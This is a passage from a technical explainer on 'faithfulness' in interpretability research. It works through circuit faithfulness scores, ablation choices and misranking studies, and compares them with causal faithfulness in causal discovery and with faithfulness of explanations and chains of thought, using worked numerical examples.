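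Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 for the network, 3.6 for the circuit and 0.4 for the empty circuit. The score is (3.6 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 3.2/3.6, or about 0.89, so the circuit restores about 89 per cent of the logit difference that the complete ablation removed. This doesn't mean that the circuit gets 89 per cent of prompts right or contains 89 per cent of the mechanism.

Faithfulness also depends on the empty circuit's result, which is independent of the circuit under test. If a milder ablation left the empty circuit at 3.0, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of 0.6/1.0 = 0.60. If the replacement signals came from sentences where "John" is the right answer, the empty circuit might be at −4.0, and faithfulness would be 7.6/8.0 = 0.95. In all three cases the circuit falls 0.4 short of the full network. A ratio is therefore much easier to judge if the paper also gives the results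 for the circuit, the full network and the empty circuit.

### Averages over prompts

With many prompts, an experimenter must also decide whether to average before or after taking the ratio. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 5, the circuit's are 2 and 4, and the empty circuit's are both 0. The network and the circuit both average 3, so the ratio of the means is 1.0. The ratios for the two prompts are 2/1 = 2.0 and 4/5 = 0.8, so the mean of the ratios is 1.4.

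The circuit was wrong by 1 on each prompt, and neither summary shows it. The errors cancel in the ratio of means, and the mean of ratios weights an error of 1 five times as heavily on the prompt where the network's value is 1 as on the one where it is 5.

Wang and colleagues took the ratio of means, while Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, took the mean of ratios. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, using the mean of ratios for the IOI circuit raises its score substantially. In the same experiments, the middle half of the prompts' scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. The researchers concluded that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

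Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. For one sentence in their subject–verb agreement data, the ratio was within 0.27 of the ideal value with a 31-edge circuit but off by about 80 when they allowed more edges. They found that such values usually occur when the full network's output hardly differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, so the denominator is close to zero. The raw gap between circuit and network tended to be smaller on those prompts. The scores also varied widely when they searched for a separate circuit for each sentence, which rules out the explanation that one average circuit fits some sentences badly.

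This explains the outliers well, but it doesn't remove the problem in the two-prompt example, where the denominators are 1 and 5 and the errors still cancel. Averaging the absolute gap on each prompt, |m(C) − m(M)|, avoids both problems. In the example, this average gap is 1, a third of the network's average.

### Scores above 1

The ratio has no upper limit. A circuit scores above 1 if it gives the right answer a larger lead than the full network does, which is common because networks contain components that lower the right answer's score. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that do this to the correct name, and they speculate that these heads keep the network from being too confident when it makes a mistake.

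Suppose one group of heads adds 6 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, so the network's logit difference is 4. A circuit that contains only the first group has a faithfulness of 6/4 = 1.5 if the empty circuit's logit difference is 0. This circuit does the task better than the full network, but it is an incomplete description of the network because it leaves out heads that affect the output.

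Hanna and Mueller report values far from 1 in both directions. They studied how a small language model, Pythia-70m, processes temporarily ambiguous sentences. In a sentence that begins "After the politician signed the bill", for example, "the bill" may be what the politician signed or the start of a new clause. Their circuits consisted of features, which are directions in the network's activations that a separately trained model picks out. A circuit of 155 features scored 0.20 on one type of sentence, and one of 65 features scored 3.48 on another. They took both deviations as evidence that they had missed important features, and reported that getting close to 1 takes many hundreds of features. They therefore limited their conclusions to the most influential features, which seems right. The 3.48 is also a mean of ratios over a small set of sentences, so a few sentences on which the network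 barely favours either reading could account for much of it.

### KL divergence

A logit difference compares only two possible answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the entire distribution over next words:

KL = sum over all words w of p_M(w) · ln( p_M(w) / p_C(w) ),

where p_M(w) is the probability that the network gives to the word w and p_C(w) is the circuit's. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

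For example, suppose the network gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60, "John" 0.10 and all other words together 0.30, while the circuit gives them 0.30, 0.05 and 0.65. "Mary" is six times as likely as "John" in both, so the logit difference is the same, and a score computed from it is a perfect 1.0. If we treat all other words as one outcome, the KL divergence is 0.6 ln 2 + 0.1 ln 2 + 0.3 ln(0.30/0.65), or about 0.25. It is above zero because the circuit moves half of each name's probability to other words.

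The better measure depends on the claim. The logit difference is appropriate for the claim that a circuit chooses between two names. If the claim is that the circuit produces the network's answer, the loss of probability matters, and KL divergence detects it. But KL divergence has no natural scale, so a value of 0.25 is hard to interpret except in comparison with other circuits on the same task. It also counts changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift from one unlikely word to another.

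### Completeness and minimality

All these formulas compare the circuit with an intact network. Wang and colleagues saw that this was not enough and added two criteria, completeness and minimality.

They explain the reason with an imaginary network that has two identical pathways, A and B, either of which can do the task alone. Suppose the logit difference is 4 if at least one pathway works and 0 otherwise. Pathway A alone then matches the network's logit difference exactly, but an account that mentions only A leaves out half of what the network uses.

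A circuit is complete if it continues to behave like the network when we damage both in the same way. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K is the circuit without K and M \ K is the network without K. If the circuit is A and we remove A, nothing remains of the circuit, so it scores 0. The network still has B and scores 4. The incompleteness score is therefore 4, as large as it can be.

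A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. For every component v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other components such that removing v makes a large difference once K is gone:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The set K is needed because pathways can be redundant. In a circuit that contains both pathways, removing A alone changes nothing, so A would look superfluous. But if B has already been removed, removing A lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0, so A belongs in the circuit.

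Even counting only whole heads, a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could not test completeness on all of them. They tried random subsets and entire groups of heads with the same function, and the incompleteness scores were small. They then used a greedy search, adding one component at a time to K to maximise the score. This search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the network's original logit difference. The circuit therefore passed the easier tests but clearly failed the hardest one. In the minimality test, every component changed the logit difference by at least 1 per cent of its original value for some choice of K, although the effect was small for several heads.

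They also tested a simpler circuit, which left out the heads that make the right answer less likely and the backup heads, which take over only when other heads fail. It differed from the full network by 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full proposed circuit, so it was better on circuit faithfulness alone. But removing random subsets or whole groups of heads was enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, because the full network did much better than the circuit without those heads. The greedy search produced similarly large scores for both circuits.

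### Scores across circuit sizes

The full network always has a circuit faithfulness of 1, so a score means little without the size of the circuit. To compare search methods rather than single circuits, Mueller and colleagues evaluate each method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the network's edges to all of them.

They also noticed that researchers were using circuit faithfulness for two different purposes. Some wanted to find the components that help the network do a task. Others wanted every component that affects the task, including those that make it worse. MIB has a separate score for each purpose. If f(C_k) is the normalised ratio for a circuit with a share k of the edges, then

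CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of scores, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1, and 0 is best. A circuit that outperforms the network raises CPR and worsens CMD.

To make circuits of different kinds comparable, Mueller and colleagues count a whole component as all of its outgoing edges. This penalizes methods that select whole components. On IOI in GPT-2 small, one such method had a CMD of 0.38, compared with 0.03 for a method that applies the same approximation to single edges. Random circuits had a CMD of 0.75, the value the formula gives if every circuit smaller than the full network recovers nothing.

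Small circuits have little effect on the areas, however. With the ten sizes in MIB, circuits of at most 1 per cent of the edges contribute about 1.4 per cent of the total area. A method could therefore fail completely at all of those sizes, match the network perfectly at all larger ones, and still get a CMD of about 0.014, better than the 0.03 above. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits of 1 to 2 per cent of the edges because larger ones are harder to interpret. Anyone interested in such circuits needs the scores at those sizes.

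*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on the benchmark. A method that averages the edge scores of four other methods had the highest CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43, and a CMD of 0.03. One series of circuits cannot produce both numbers, because if the curve averages 2.43, the area between it and 1 is at least 1.43. The method must have selected different edges for each score. Hanna and colleagues describe how this can happen. Taking the edges with the highest positive effects gives a circuit that performs better, while taking the edges with the largest effects in either direction keeps those that lower performance. A high CPR is evidence that a method finds helpful components, but not that the resulting circuit behaves like the network.

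Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit for IOI, so that they could test whether a method ranks the true edges above the others. Guessing scores about 0.5 on this test. Ablating each edge separately and measuring the exact effect gave a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 small, the best in their comparison, but scored only 0.28 on the edge-ranking test. The two results come from different networks, and they suggest that this slow method may have done worse because they ran it on fewer examples. Still, a method can do well on the behavioural score in one network and badly at finding the true edges in another.

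### Overlap with known circuits

For a while, researchers often judged automatic search methods by comparing their results with circuits that people had found by hand. Edge attribution patching (EAP) did well on this test. Ablating all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small one by one is slow, so EAP estimates every effect at once. For an edge from u to v, the estimate is

(z′_u − z_u) · (gradient of the loss with respect to the input of v),

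where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted prompt. The gradient gives the effect of a very small change, and EAP extrapolates from it to a complete replacement. This goes wrong if the loss is flat near the clean prompt and changes further away. EAP-IG, the method that Hanna and colleagues proposed, averages the gradient over five points between the corrupted and the clean input.

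Both methods found most of the components in the hand-identified circuits, but the circuits they produced did not work equally well. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits recovered none of the model's performance until they had about 1,000 edges. The main omission was the edge from the token input to the first MLP, without which little else in the network can function. Leaving out such an edge barely changes the overlap with a known circuit, but it can reduce circuit faithfulness to zero. EAP-IG did as well as EAP or better on all six tasks that Hanna and colleagues tested. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact ablation quickly passed 0.8.

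They then ran the circuit for each task on the other tasks. In one task the network completes "Tirana, the capital of", and in another it names the category of a word, as in "diamonds, and other". The two circuits share 58 per cent of the nodes that appear in either. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, relative to the score of the capitals circuit, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and circuit faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86. This is unsurprising, because circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical circuits succeed.

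Circuit faithfulness also doesn't require a known circuit, which may itself be wrong. These advantages are good reasons to prefer it to overlap as a test of whether a circuit works, but weaker reasons to treat it as a test of whether someone has found the right circuit, since many circuits can reach the same score, as Hanna and colleagues acknowledge.

### Six choices that define an ablation

Later in 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examined how much the score depends on the way researchers ablate the rest of the network. It lists six choices, and seven earlier studies had each made a different combination of them. The table shows the options and which ones were used in two evaluations described above.

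| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, features | heads | heads and MLPs |
| What to ablate | components, edges, whole paths | components | edges |
| Replacement value | zero, noise, mean, value from another input | mean | value from the corrupted copy |
| Token positions | all, or only some | some | all |
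| Direction | remove normal signals, or restore them in a corrupted run | remove | remove |
| Set | the circuit, or everything else | everything else | everything else |

The last two choices together give four tests. Ablating everything outside the circuit should preserve the behaviour, and ablating the circuit itself should destroy it. In a corrupted run, restoring the circuit's normal signals should bring the behaviour back, and restoring everything else should not. Restoring the circuit differs from ablating everything outside it because a restored component's signal can also travel along edges outside the circuit. This can make a circuit that lacks some necessary edges look more faithful than it is.

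The researchers re-evaluated the IOI circuit under several combinations of ablation settings. Wang and colleagues had obtained a score of 87 per cent by replacing whole components with means at selected token positions. Ablating edges instead of components raised the score substantially, and ablating at every token position lowered it. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Scores were higher when the mean was taken over more reference sentences, and they also varied with the order of the names in the prompt. Some combinations gave scores above 100 per cent or below zero.

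The most troubling of these results came from ablating edges at selected token positions. This test best matches the claim made by Wang and colleagues, who described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, but the median score was well over 100 per cent. If they had used this test in 2022, they might have included different edges.

A small compiled transformer shows why the "right" circuit can depend on the ablation. It implements a known program that outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge carries information from the token input to an attention head, but the program uses only the token positions from it. Every input has the same positions, so resampling changes nothing and the edge seems unnecessary. Zero ablation removes the positions, and the program fails. Earlier researchers had tested three search methods, all based on resampling, against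 the circuit that zero ablation requires, and found that none recovered it fully. All three perfectly recovered the circuit that resampling requires once they worked at the level of edges.

The ablation should match the claim being made about the circuit. If the circuit is described in terms of edges, the test should ablate edges, and if it is described in terms of token positions, the test should ablate at individual positions. The right replacement value is zero if the claim includes how the network works out that a name should come next, and the mean if the claim covers only how it works out which name.

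### When the worse circuit scores higher

In practice, researchers often use the score to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it ranks two circuits of the same size correctly. They scored each circuit by negative KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured how often it gave the same answer as the full network on another 100 prompts. For Greater-Than, they counted any valid year as correct. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher score did worse on the second measure. They always used resampling for the second measure, whatever ablation they used for the score.

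They began with circuits that other researchers had published for four language-model tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than. They made variants by replacing anywhere from one component to three quarters of the circuit with components from outside it. Because they used no search method, any misranking had to come from the evaluation.

When the score also used resampling, it misranked between 4.4 and 7.8 per cent of the pairs of variants. Under zero ablation, the rate for Greater-Than rose from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher score gave a valid year about 26 percentage points less often on average. But in comparisons between the published IOI circuit and its variants, the misranking rate was higher under mean ablation (33.9 per cent) than under zero ablation (3.9 per cent).

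Geng and colleagues then ran four automatic search methods, EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, on the same four tasks. ACDC tests edges one at a time and removes those with little effect, while Edge-SP learns by optimisation which edges to keep. They compared circuits in pairs, with both circuits in a pair coming from the same method. The loss in the table is the average drop in performance, in percentage points, from choosing the higher-scoring circuit in a misranked pair.

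| Method | Misranked, resampling | Loss | Misranked, zero ablation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 | 42.9% | 11.75 |
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.82 | 44.1% | 4.07 |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 39.9% | 1.40 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.10 | 37.6% | 1.44 |

The rates under resampling are high, but most of the losses are small. Geng and colleagues ran each of the 100 test prompts with three different replacements, so on a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of one percentage point means three more wrong answers in 300 runs. They also set no minimum difference for counting a pair as misranked. Many of the reversals are probably near-ties that another set of prompts could have ordered differently. The results under zero ablation are harder to dismiss because more of the losses are large. Among the variants of published circuits, about two thirds of the misrankings led to a loss of at least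 5 percentage points, compared with about one in nine under resampling.

Other formulas didn't help. For the circuits that the search methods found, the overall misranking rate under resampling was 18.0 per cent with KL divergence, 16.4 per cent with logit differences and 17.6 per cent with probability differences.

The study's benchmark measures behaviour under resampling rather than comparing circuits with a known mechanism. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a circuit can match the network's answers without being the mechanism that produces them. The 53.4 per cent therefore shows that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits differently. A researcher who trusts zero ablation more could read it as evidence against resampling.

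Their experiments on ten small models with built-in circuits partly address this objection, because the correct circuits are known. On resampled test prompts, the built-in circuits agreed with their networks at least 97 per cent of the time, which supports the yardstick. Zero ablation did very badly on some of these models. In one, it misranked 72 per cent of the comparisons between the built-in circuit and an altered version, with an average loss of 61 percentage points. Resampling misranked about 1 per cent for the same model.

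Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit receive replaced inputs, and a worse circuit may happen to perform better with them. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error persisted on both sets of prompts and the loss was at least half a percentage point. They left both circuits unchanged but restored the normal signals to some of the ablated connections, trying up to 50 combinations for each pair. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one combination reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the available groups of connections was enough.

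The result is good evidence that the surrounding signals can determine which circuit scores higher, even when the replacements come from real prompts. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because a search with 50 attempts has many chances to find a combination that works. Restoring the signals is not a better way to score circuits either, since they may carry information that the circuit could not have computed itself.

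## How to tell which faithfulness is meant

Papers on causal discovery and papers on circuits mostly use "faithfulness" without a qualifier. Both discuss graphs, interventions and dependence, so readers can easily apply a conclusion from one field to the other. The table compares the two notions.

| | Causal faithfulness | Circuit faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Property of | a causal graph and a distribution, taken together | a circuit in a particular trained network |
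| Assumed or measured | assumed, though data can expose some violations | measured by ablation |
| Degrees | none; the strong version adds a threshold λ but still either holds or fails | a continuous score |
| Relative to | a set of variables | a task, its prompts, an output measure and an ablation |
| Failure means | two variables are independent although the graph connects them | with the rest ablated, the circuit's output differs from the network's |
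| What follows if it holds | given the causal Markov condition, the independences identify the Markov equivalence class | the circuit reproduces the network's output under these conditions, as other circuits may too |

*Causal Razors* (Lam, 2023) distinguishes causal faithfulness as a property from the assumption that the true graph has it. With unlimited data, we could check whether the distribution is causally faithful to a given graph, but we couldn't check the assumption because we don't know which graph is the true one. In the earlier example with coefficients 2, 3 and −6, the distribution was causally faithful to the wrong graph. The wording also varies between papers. Lam's definition includes the causal Markov condition, and Ramsey and colleagues give "stability" as another name for the assumption.

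The two kinds of failure also differ in how easy they are to notice. When causal effects cancel, PC deletes an arrow without warning, whereas an unfaithful circuit gets a poor score, which the experimenter sees immediately.

A circuit's faithfulness score applies only to the prompts used to compute it. Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, and circuits from different groups shared almost no edges.

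### A perfect score without causal faithfulness

Two small linear models, with coefficients chosen for easy arithmetic, show that neither notion implies the other. X is the input and Y is the output. X and the noise terms are independent of one another, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The noise is needed because without it C below would determine X exactly, which alone would make causal faithfulness fail.

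Model 1 has three parallel routes from X to Y:

A = X + N_A
B = −X + N_B
C = 4X + N_C
Y = A + B + C + N_Y

We measure the output as the average rise in Y when X rises by one unit. The routes through A, B and C contribute 1, −1 and 4, so the full model's response is 4. To test the circuit {C}, we replace A and B with their means, both 0, and the response is still 4. Ablating C as well reduces the response to 0, so the circuit's score is (4 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 1.0. Zero ablation and resampling A and B from unrelated runs give the same result.

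Causal faithfulness nevertheless fails. The X terms in A and B cancel, so Y = C + N_A + N_B + N_Y, and X and Y are independent given C. The graph does not imply this independence, because the paths through A and B remain active when we condition on C.

If the noise is normal, there is a second violation. X and A have covariance 1, but conditioning on Y reduces it by 4 × 5/20 = 1, to zero, so they are independent given Y. PC therefore deletes the edge between X and A. It also puts arrowheads at both ends of the edge between B and Y, a contradiction that at least shows something is wrong.

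A and B do affect the output. Setting A to 5 by hand instead of 0 raises the expected value of Y by 5. The circuit {A, C} scores 1.25 and {B, C} scores 0.75. Yet {C} passes the completeness and minimality tests of Wang and colleagues. Removing C leaves a response of 0 in both the circuit and the full model, because A and B cancel in the full model. Those tests only remove components that belong to the circuit, so they never test A and B separately.

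The words "necessary" and "sufficient" can mislead here. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls a circuit necessary if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is patched. By these definitions {C} is sufficient, but A is necessary, because ablating A alone lowers the response from 4 to 3. In ordinary usage, A could not be necessary if {C} were sufficient without it. The two results are compatible only because B keeps running when A alone is ablated but is patched when {C} is tested.

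Model 1 also shows why causal faithfulness is relative to a set of variables. Suppose we record only X, C and Y. The causal graph is X → C → Y, with N_A + N_B + N_Y as the noise in Y. This graph implies that X and Y are independent given C, and no other independence holds, so causal faithfulness is satisfied. A researcher with these three variables would have a correct causal model in which C is the only route from X to Y. If A and B are added to the data, the same independence violates causal faithfulness.

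Assuming causal faithfulness for all five variables rules out the exact cancellation, but it doesn't rule out circuits like {C}. If we change every coefficient by a tiny random amount, causal faithfulness holds with probability one, by the measure-zero theorem for normal noise. A and B still almost cancel, though, so {C} still scores almost exactly 1.

Mazaheri and colleagues discuss another assumption, intervention faithfulness, which requires that intervening on a variable change all of its descendants. Model 1 satisfies it, because changing X shifts A, B, C and Y, and changing A, B or C shifts Y. The model with coefficients 2, 3 and −6 violates it, because changing X does not change Z. A paper that assumes intervention faithfulness has therefore not assumed causal faithfulness.

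### Causal faithfulness with a low score

Model 2 has two routes that work in the same direction:

A = X + N_A
B = 3X + N_B
Y = A + B + N_Y

The full response is again 4. Ablating B leaves a response of 1, so the circuit {A} scores 0.25.

To check causal faithfulness, let the noise and X be normal, so that independence is the same as zero partial correlation. The six pairs of variables, with four possible conditioning sets each, give 24 cases. The partial correlation is zero in only two of them, between A and B given X and between X and Y given A and B. The graph implies both independences, so causal faithfulness holds. The weakest of the other 22 correlations is −0.16, between X and A given Y, so the model also satisfies the strong version described by Uhler and colleagues with λ = 0.1.

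This half of the proof does not depend on choosing a circuit as poor as {A}. In the same model, {B} scores 0.75 and {A, B} scores 1.0. Causal faithfulness depends only on the graph and the distribution, which stay the same whichever circuit is scored, so it cannot imply any of these scores.

### Faithful explanations in language processing

Researchers who explain language-processing systems were using the word "faithfulness" before the work on the IOI circuit. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful interpretation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and contrasts this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the interpretation. If a judge is shown a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, a plausible but unfaithful explanation of the prediction may be the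 worst kind, because the judge will rely on it.

A useful explanation can be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted words and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They therefore argue that human judgements of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring its faithfulness.

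The phrase "faithful interpretability" has been traced to a 1985 volume on the foundations of mathematics, but the shared wording is probably a coincidence. In logic, an interpretation of one theory in another translates theorems into theorems, and it is faithful if no non-theorem becomes a theorem. This is closer in form to causal faithfulness than to circuit faithfulness, because causal faithfulness is also the converse of another condition, the Markov condition.

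Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the existing tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning on them is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

They set these out without endorsing them. Inferring from a high circuit score that the circuit is the network's mechanism relies on something like the first assumption. Model 1 is a counterexample because {C} and the full model respond identically on average but use different routes. The third assumption underlies erasure tests, which delete the supposedly important words and check whether the decision changes, or keep only those words and check whether it stays the same. Circuit ablation applies the same idea to parts of a network instead of words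 in an input.

Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted to replace the yes-or-no notion of faithfulness with a graded one. Because an explanation simplifies the model, a critic can always find an input where the two diverge. They asked for measures of when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, perhaps for one task or one region of inputs. The circuit score is graded and task-specific, as they wanted, but it measures agreement in outputs rather than in reasoning.

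### Explanatory and behavioural faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, name these two kinds of agreement separately. Behavioural faithfulness means that the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, and the authors cite the work of Wang and colleagues as an example. Explanatory faithfulness is how closely the intermediate activations given by the explanation match the network's, layer by layer, over some distribution of inputs.

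On an input of X = 2, the full version of Model 1 has average values of 2 for A, −2 for B and 8 for C. With only {C} intact, the averages are 0, 0 and 8. The output averages 8 in both cases, so the circuit is behaviourally faithful on this measure, but two of its three intermediate values are wrong. An explanation that matches every layer, including the final one, must also match the output.

We could apply the same comparison to a circuit in GPT-2 small by recording its heads' activations in the ablated run and in the intact network. The usual score would not reveal a difference in activations if the final answer stayed the same. The comparison is harder for an explanation in words, which has no activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore want explanations detailed enough to run, like pseudocode that someone could turn into a working program. Their definition does not specify how close the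 match must be or how to measure the distance, so it does not yield a number on its own.

They also argue that each network has a unique "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of its learned internal structure, which other explanations match to varying degrees. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) instead treats interpretations as non-unique, since the same circuit can be described at different levels of detail. The two positions are compatible if the first is about what the network computes and the second is about how people describe it.

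In the second paper, a description of a circuit is η-faithful if its output differs from the circuit's by at most η on the task. Circuit faithfulness instead compares a circuit with a network, so a description can be faithful to a circuit that matches the network poorly.

### Graded faithfulness in causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model is an accurate simplification of a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define graded faithfulness. The researcher links parts of the network to variables in a simple algorithm, makes matching interventions in both, and measures how similar the results are. The score depends on the choice of similarity measure, the probability of each intervention, and the summary statistic, such as an average.

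Their worked example is a task with two pairs of shapes. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A simple algorithm decides whether each pair matches, then compares the two decisions. If the input is square, square, triangle, pentagon, the answer is "false" because only the first pair matches. The experimenter then replaces the network's activations linked to the decision about the first pair with their values from a run where that pair was square and triangle. With the same change, the algorithm would find that neither pair matches and answer "true". If the network works like the algorithm, its answer should change too.

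Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such replacements after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that matched the algorithm every time, including when they replaced both decisions at once.

This test is stricter than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs. If every replacement value comes from the input the network is already processing, the replacements change nothing, and the accuracy measures only whether the outputs agree. Behavioural agreement is therefore a special case of graded faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues say that logit difference and KL divergence fit the same scheme, so their "graded faithfulness" covers many different scores.

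Their treatment of circuits shows that a circuit score by itself supports only a narrow claim. They represent that claim as a causal model with three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the connections outside the circuit have been cut. The claim is that the behaviour persists when those connections are cut. This model has no variables for the steps inside the circuit, so it would be the same whether the IOI circuit worked by detecting the repeated name or in some other way. Testing an account of those steps requires a larger model, with a variable for each step and interventions on each one.

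### Faithful chains of thought

Faithfulness can also be a property of a chain of thought, the written reasoning that a language model produces before its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) requires the prompt to influence the answer only through the written reasoning. In a typical failure, a misleading hint in the prompt changes the answer, but the reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint.

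Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, draw a graph in which each step has arrows from the earlier steps that logically support it. For every step, and for the answer, they measure

I(step; other earlier steps | supporting steps),

where I is conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when the step is independent of the other earlier steps once its supporting steps are known. The sum over all steps, divided by the total dependence on earlier steps, is their measure of unfaithfulness.

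A positive value means that two steps are dependent although the graph implies they are independent. In causal discovery, this would violate the causal Markov condition, not causal faithfulness. If the written steps logically support the answer but do not influence it, because the model would have given the same answer anyway, the graph has an arrow without a dependence. This resembles a violation of causal faithfulness, but it does not increase Liu and colleagues' measure of unfaithfulness. Other researchers test for this case by checking whether the answer depends on the written reasoning at all.

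Even figures that seem to measure the same thing may not be comparable. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares an earlier figure of 39 per cent for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with its own figures of 74.8 and 94.8 per cent from two classifiers. It attributes the gap to different definitions. One kind of classifier, for example, only looks for words that refer to the hint.

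### Three questions to ask of a sentence

1. *What is faithful to what?* In causal discovery it is a distribution to a causal graph. In circuit evaluation it is a circuit to a network. If the sentence is about an algorithm, a description or a written chain of reasoning, it uses one of the other senses.
2. *Does the writer assume it or report it?* "Under faithfulness, the algorithm recovers the equivalence class" states an assumption. "The circuit has a faithfulness of 0.87" reports a measurement, and the reader needs to know the task, the prompts, the formula and the ablation.
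3. *What result would show that it had failed?* For causal faithfulness, it would be an independence that the graph does not imply. For circuit faithfulness, it would be a change in the output when the rest of the network is ablated. For explanatory faithfulness, it would be a mismatch in the intermediate activations, even if the outputs agree.

The sentence "The graph we recovered is faithful to the model" is ambiguous, because "graph" could mean a causal graph or a circuit, and "model" could mean a probability distribution or a neural network. If the writer next gives a score under mean ablation, they mean circuit faithfulness. If they next say that every independence in the data matches a d-separation, they mean causal faithfulness, but have established it only for the recovered graph, which may not be the true one.

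## Checking whether a high-scoring circuit is the only one

A circuit can match a network perfectly while other circuits match it just as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through an example with only two internal nodes, which is small enough to show exactly which evidence can distinguish between such circuits.

### Two sufficient pathways

The input X is 0 or 1. Nodes A and B each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

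A = X
B = X
Y = A or B

The network therefore outputs Y = X. This is overdetermination, where several pathways can each produce the behaviour alone. The network is also a precise version of the one Wang and colleagues imagined when they argued for a completeness test.

There are four possible circuits: {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. We score each one by setting every node outside it to 0. With only A intact, Y is "A or 0", and with only B intact, Y is "0 or B". Both equal X. The circuit {A, B} leaves nothing to ablate, so the output is unchanged. The empty circuit always outputs 0, so it is wrong whenever X is 1. Three of the four circuits therefore have a perfect score.

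Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between {A} and {B}, which have one node each, and it eliminates {A, B}, the only circuit that includes everything the network uses. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two nodes alike must rank {A} and {B} equally.

Now we intervene on one node at a time and compare each circuit's output with the network's. If the node belongs to the circuit, we set it to the same value there. Otherwise, the node remains at 0 in the circuit, so the circuit's output doesn't change.

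| | No intervention | A set to 0 | A set to 1 | B set to 0 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | X | X | 1 | X | 1 |
| {A} | X | 0 | 1 | X | X |
| {B} | X | X | X | 0 | 1 |
| {A, B} | X | X | 1 | X | 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting A to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever the input is, but {B} still outputs X, so it doesn't match the network when X is 0. Setting A to 0 leaves the network's output at X, because B still works, but {A} now outputs 0. Only {A, B} matches the network in every column.

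Wang and colleagues' completeness test would set A to 0 in both the network and the circuit {A}. Setting B to 1 goes further, because B lies outside {A}. Such an intervention would also have exposed the circuit {C} in the earlier linear model with three routes.

Adding interventions can only shorten the list of circuits that match perfectly. Without them, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the right report for this network is that either pathway suffices, not that A is the circuit.

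### Interchange interventions

An activation in a real network is a long vector, so setting A to 1 has no obvious equivalent. Interchange interventions, the replacements Geiger and colleagues used in the shapes task, avoid this problem by taking a component's value from a run on a source input and inserting it into a run on a base input.

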